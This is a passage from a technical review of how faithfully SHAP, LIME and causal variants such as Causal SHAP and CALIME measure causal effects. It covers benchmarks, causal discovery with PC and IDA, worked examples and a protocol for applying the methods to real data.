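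Human edits vary too. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of different edits made from the same review and instruction. In most pairs, the two edits ended up within one star of each other, so the choice of editor can slightly change the "true" effect.

LIBERTy's equations are partly arbitrary. The CV equation codes Black, Hispanic, white and Asian applicants as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each step raises education by the same amount. Toker and colleagues argue that the graphs don't need to match the real world, because the benchmark measures effects on the model. This is true for direct effects, but total effects also depend on the graph. Without the arrow from gender to education, the same model would have a different true effect for gender, and a method that changed only the gendered words would score better.

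The graphs also affect what the benchmark can show about bias. Toker and colleagues report that Llama and GPT-4o respond less to demographic concepts than the trained models do, and suggest that developers trained them to respond less. But in the workplace violence data, GPT-4o responded more to race than any other model, and Llama hardly responded to any concept, including seniority and years of experience. Neither model had been given data from the invented equations, which could explain weak responses even if developers hadn't deliberately trained for them.

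The models are old by current standards. CEBaB tested models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the newest in LIBERTy date from 2024. Their age matters most for written counterfactuals, because a stronger model might make better edits than Gemini-1.5-Pro did. It might still not beat matching, since even a model that edits perfectly wouldn't have the equations behind an invented dataset unless someone supplied them.

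### Testing SHAP inside a language model

Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy evaluates ordinary word-level SHAP or LIME. Researchers could run a rough test with CEBaB, because some of its edits remove a concept completely. They could add up the SHAP or LIME scores of the words that express the concept and compare the sum with the change in the model's output. They would still have to decide how to treat words such as "excellent" that apply to two concepts.

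Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on the internal activity of a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express this activity as many features, few of which are active at once. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then increased 116 features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

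Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP scores did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effects. Other attribution methods agreed with SHAP much better than any of them agreed with the effects measured by intervention, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

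SHAP explained the probe, but the interventions measured effects on GPT-2, which puts SHAP at a disadvantage in this test. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. Weak agreement between SHAP and the interventions therefore doesn't show that SHAP described the probe incorrectly.

The result for direction also follows partly from how SHAP works. With a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its averages in the test and background reviews. Both sets are random samples of similar reviews, so this difference, including its sign, is mostly noise. The weight itself, which is the slope, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

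Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Among active features, they correlated weakly with the direction of the effects (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network). Xie and Al-Moubayed also added a clause expressing an opinion to neutral sentences and deleted the only emotional word from other sentences. After additions, attribution scores for the edited sentences identified the changed features fairly well (0.79, where chance is 0.5), but after deletions they were barely better than chance (0.52). This is probably because deleting a word tends to switch features off, and SHAP gives a feature that is usually off a score close to zero when it is off.

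## Judging explanations when the causal graph is unknown

On real data, we can answer some questions about an explanation by rerunning the model on changed inputs. Answering the rest requires a causal graph or an experiment, and learning the graph from data introduces further errors.

### What rerunning the model can settle

We can check a direct effect on the model without a graph by rerunning the model, as in the loan test by Chen and colleagues. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) explain in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* that this works because a prediction causes none of the features, so we can identify its direct causes without knowing how the features affect one another.

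KernelSHAP and LIME both use random samples, so their scores can vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this noise by rerunning both methods on unchanged inputs. It then tested whether sorting people's ages into bins changed the score for age by more than the noise. Binning did so for KernelSHAP in all six planned conditions, but for LIME in only two. Without the reruns, some of LIME's random variation could have been mistaken for an effect of binning.

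Finding the direct causes of the outcome takes slightly more knowledge. Cheng and colleagues' conditions require us to know that the outcome causes none of the features. For 30 features, that is 30 facts, while a full causal order involves 435 pairs. Cheng and colleagues also prove that we can remove some false alarms due to hidden causes by excluding features statistically unrelated to the outcome. However, this would also exclude the staircase switches, which violate one of the proof's assumptions.

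Total effects are harder, because no number of reruns can tell us how soil moisture would respond to watering.

### Why several graphs fit the same data

Suppose watering, moisture and yield are all related, but watering and yield become unrelated once we know the moisture. Three graphs produce this pattern:

- watering → moisture → yield
- watering ← moisture ← yield
- watering ← moisture → yield

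More data can't tell them apart, but any farmer could rule out the second. If moisture were a collider, the data would look different, because watering and yield would be unrelated until we knew the moisture.

Graphs that imply the same pattern form an equivalence class. As Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, explain, they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unlinked causes. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter and Clark, tries to find the class:

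1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are unrelated.
3. Remove the link between any two that become unrelated when we condition on one of their neighbours, then on two, and so on.
4. If two unlinked variables share a neighbour that was not needed to make them unrelated, point both arrows at that neighbour.
5. Direct any other link that could only point one way without creating a loop or a new collider. Leave the rest undirected.

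A simulated dataset about lung cancer shows how this works:

$$\text{risk} = 2 \times \text{smoking} + 1.2 \times \text{stress} + \text{noise}$$
$$\text{coffee} = 2 \times \text{smoking} + \text{stress} + \text{noise}$$

Smoking and stress are unrelated, so PC removes the link between them. Coffee and risk become unrelated once we know both smoking and stress, so PC removes that link too. Coffee and risk are each still linked to both smoking and stress, which are not linked to each other. PC therefore correctly points all four remaining arrows away from smoking and stress.

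PC assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no effects that cancel exactly. It can also be unstable when data is limited. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015) describes a test on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in only 63 samples. The order of the columns should make no difference, but when researchers shuffled it 25 times, only about 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 links in each graph appeared in almost all the graphs. A variant called PC-stable finds the same links whatever the order.

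### How Causal SHAP works

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines PC with IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent", where a DAG is a causal graph without loops). For each graph in the equivalence class, IDA fits a linear regression of the outcome on a feature and that feature's direct causes. The feature's coefficient is its total effect in that graph. If the outcome causes the feature in that graph, the effect is zero.

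Causal SHAP has six steps:

1. Learn the graph with PC.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow with IDA, averaging over the possible graphs.
3. Multiply the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome, and add up the paths. This gives the feature's total effect, *W_i*.
4. Calculate causal Shapley values, *c_i*, by drawing the missing features from the learned graph.
5. Multiply each value by the feature's share of the total effects, *γ_i* = |*W_i*| / Σ|*W_j*|.
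6. Rescale the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average:

$$\phi_i = \gamma_i c_i \times \frac{f(x) - E[f(X)]}{\sum_j \gamma_j c_j}$$

Steps 5 and 6 cause errors even in simple cases. Suppose *f* = 3*x₁* + *x₂*, the features are independent with mean zero, and both equal 1 in the instance being explained. Their effects are 3 and 1, and the causal Shapley values from step 4 already match them. Step 5 multiplies these values by 3/4 and 1/4, which counts the strength of each effect twice. After rescaling, the scores are 3.6 and 0.4.

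The signs can also flip. If *x₂* is −4 instead, the true contributions are 3 and −4, so the prediction is 1 below average. The reweighted values are 2.25 and −1, which add up to 1.25. Step 6 multiplies both by −0.8 to make the total −1, and the final scores of −1.8 and 0.8 both have the wrong sign.

The method also weights the values from step 4, which describe the model, by effects on the outcome. A feature that doesn't affect the outcome therefore scores zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. This can be useful for choosing interventions, but it makes the scores unreliable for debugging a model.

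### What the Causal SHAP tests measured

Ng and colleagues tested the method on the lung cancer data, using ordinary SHAP on a model without coffee as the reference. Most of the figures they call root mean squared errors are sums of squared errors that leave out coffee. The last two rows of the table give recalculated errors, using zero as the correct score for coffee.

| | Reference | Causal SHAP | Independent SHAP | KernelSHAP | Asymmetric Shapley |
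|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.95 | 3.24 | 5.94 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.91 |
| Coffee | – | 0.00 | 1.82 | 1.95 | −0.08 |
| Error without coffee | | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| Error with coffee | | 0.07 | 1.28 | 1.61 | 1.05 |

Causal SHAP has the smallest error whether or not we include coffee, the one feature designed to mislead, but the method in second place changes. The scores seem to come from a single case, since averages over many cases would not make smoking 20 times as important as stress. A simpler way to use the learned graph is to drop coffee once PC has shown that it isn't a cause, then run ordinary SHAP, which gives the reference scores exactly.

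In the second test, diet and sleep affect body mass index, which affects cardiovascular risk. Sleep scored 3.64 in the reference, 2.24 with Causal SHAP and 0.32 with KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's low score is reasonable if read as a direct effect. Causal SHAP's score is probably below the reference because the method divides credit between sleep and body mass index, which the comparison left out. In both tests, the data determine the direction of every arrow, so neither covers cases where several graphs are possible.

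Ng and colleagues used an insertion test on two medical datasets. The test adds features in order of their scores and measures how well the model predicts at each step. Causal SHAP had the best accuracy (AUC) on both datasets, with 0.8594 compared with 0.8589 for the runner-up on irritable bowel syndrome, and 0.6271 compared with 0.6263 on colorectal cancer. Both leads are much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.02 across five runs.

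Even a large lead on the insertion test would not have shown that a method's explanations reflect true causal effects, because any feature that helps prediction can raise the score. In the simulated lung cancer data, coffee has no effect on risk, but its correlation with risk is 0.82, compared with 0.72 for smoking. Adding coffee first could therefore improve the insertion score.

### CALIME

*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) changes how LIME creates altered copies of the instance being explained. The method, CALIME, learns a causal graph from the data and directly changes only the features that have no causes in the graph. It then uses regressions to update the features downstream. If age affects education, for example, a copy can't have a different education level unless its age also changes. The rest of the procedure is the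 same as in LIME.

This makes the copies more realistic but the coefficients harder to interpret. Suppose every copy's temperature is exactly 0.8 × season and the model is 2 × temperature. A slope of 2 for temperature then fits the outputs as well as a slope of 1.6 for season. The Lasso can use either slope or a mix of the two, so the score does not reliably measure a direct effect or a total effect.

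Cinquini and Guidotti measured how well the linear explanation fitted the model's outputs on the copies. In their main comparison, CALIME fitted better than LIME on all four datasets, with an *R²* of 0.68 against LIME's 0.49 on wine quality but only 0.661 against 0.657 on banknotes. However, they judged each method on its own copies, and some sets of copies are easier for a linear model to fit. CALIME's copies were also closer to real data, and its explanations were more stable when they used more than four features, but it took about ten times as long as LIME. None of these measures involves comparing a score with a causal effect.

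### Scoring a feature under every plausible graph

If several graphs are plausible, we can calculate the score under each one and report the range:

1. Learn the equivalence class, and rule out graphs that contradict known facts, such as the order of events.
2. List the remaining graphs. Add any with hidden common causes that experts consider likely, since PC assumes there are none.
3. Calculate the feature's effect or score separately under each graph.
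4. Report every distinct value, along with the minimum and maximum.
5. Repeat the process on random subsets of the data, because the learned class may itself be wrong.

*A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) describes how to get the possible total effects from the R package pcalg. All the payoffs in one Shapley value calculation must come from the same graph. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) shows that choosing each feature's causes separately can produce combinations that no single graph allows. The reported range may then be too wide.

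Consider a linear model that predicts alertness from the previous day's exercise and sleep:

$$\text{alertness} = \text{sleep} - 0.3 \times \text{exercise}$$

The two features, exercise and sleep, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Exercise may help people sleep, or well-rested people may exercise more. A hidden cause, such as a flexible job, could also affect both. The table gives the results for someone one unit above average on both.

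| Graph | Total effect of exercise | Total effect of sleep | Causal Shapley value of exercise | Causal Shapley value of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise → sleep | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Sleep → exercise | −0.30 | 0.82 | −0.21 | 0.91 |
| Hidden common cause | −0.30 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 1.00 |

Sleep helps under every graph. The effect of exercise ranges from −0.30 to 0.30 across the graphs, so we can't tell whether it helps or harms. Marginal SHAP gives exercise −0.30 whatever the graph, which hides this uncertainty.

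How we summarise the values also matters. Averaging the effects of exercise from the first two graphs gives zero, although no graph in the table gives that value. Maathuis and colleagues rank features by their smallest absolute effect, which is 0.30 for exercise. This correctly shows that exercise matters, but it leaves out the direction of the effect, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to exercise.

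Knowing the order of events reduces the number of graphs that fit the data. If we didn't know that alertness came last, and assumed no hidden causes, six graphs would fit. The effect of exercise on alertness would be 0.3 in two of them, −0.3 in one, and 0 in the three where alertness affects exercise. *CAGE* (2024), a method for computing overall importance scores, accepts a partial causal order when the full graph is unknown.

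*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) makes it practical to count the equivalent graphs that agree, which gives more detail than a range alone. The share that agree is not necessarily a probability, because graphs that fit the data equally well may not be equally likely to be true.

Few methods come with this kind of check. Ng and colleagues leave uncertainty about the graph to future work, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* leaves errors in the graph to future work. Reversing arrows is a good first check, since it was the most harmful change in the tests of causal integrated gradients.

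### Checks against laboratory experiments

Gene experiments offer a rare chance to test learned graphs on a large scale. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used data from two cell lines in which scientists had reduced the activity of individual genes with CRISPR, 622 genes in one line and 383 in the other. Each dataset covered more than 160,000 cells, and the researchers held back 20% for evaluation. Each method listed which genes affect which others, and the researchers compared the lists with the measured effects and with databases of known interactions.

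Causal discovery methods, including PC, did not outperform non-causal ones such as GRNBoost, which uses tree models to predict each gene from the others. Methods that also learned from the CRISPR interventions did no better than those that used only undisturbed cells. The study did not test SHAP, but its results are a serious reason for caution about Causal SHAP and any other method that relies on a learned graph.

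*When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to investigate why gene network inference fails. On clean data, the two best causal methods scored above 0.94 out of 1 at finding the true links. Real measurements often record genes with low activity as zero. When the simulated data contained many of these false zeros, simple correlation did best. Hidden common causes also removed most of the differences between methods.

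IDA is sensitive to missing variables too. In simulated gene knockouts from *Joint estimation of causal effects from observational and intervention gene expression data*, the rank correlation between its estimates and the true effects fell from 0.42 to 0.08 when three genes were hidden. For a method that also learned from the knockouts, the correlation fell only from 0.71 to 0.67. Results with real cells can be better. According to *miRLAB*, a large share of the gene regulation IDA found in one study overlapped with the results of later knockdown experiments.

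The review *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* describes a direct test of a SHAP result. ProteinTalks researchers trained a model on protein measurements from cells exposed to many different disturbances. SHAP pointed to AKR1C3 as a target associated with resistance. The researchers reduced its activity with siRNA, which blocks a gene's product, and the results supported its proposed role.

This shows that SHAP can help researchers choose a worthwhile experiment, but one success isn't enough to judge how reliable its rankings are. We would also need to know how many other high-ranking proteins failed the same test and how many low-ranking ones would have passed.

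### A protocol for real data

1. **State the target.** Write down the feature, the change in its value, the people or cases concerned, and whether the effect is on the model or the outcome. Stop if nobody can say what changing the feature would mean in practice. If the target is a direct effect on the model, step 3 is enough.
2. **State the graph.** For each arrow, note whether it comes from an experiment, the order of events, expert opinion or the data. For an effect on the outcome, stop if the outcome may cause the feature, or if an unrecorded variable probably affects both and the graph offers no way to correct for it.
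3. **Run the model-side checks.** Change the input and rerun the model, repeat the explanation with new random samples, and retrain the model. Stop if the score is no larger than its own noise, or if its sign changes between equally accurate models. If the target is a direct effect, also stop if the score disagrees with the reruns. Passing these checks says nothing about effects on the outcome.
4. **Vary the graph.** Recalculate the score under every plausible graph, including those with likely hidden causes. If the range includes zero, stop and report that the direction is unknown.
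5. **Test the top features by experiment.** Include some low-ranking features for comparison, and decide in advance what counts as an effect. *Causal Learning via Manifold Regularization*, for example, judges the change after a gene knockout against the gene's normal variation. Stop if the effect has the opposite sign to the score, or if the top features do no better than the low-ranking ones. If the experiment is too small to distinguish a useful effect from none, the question remains open.
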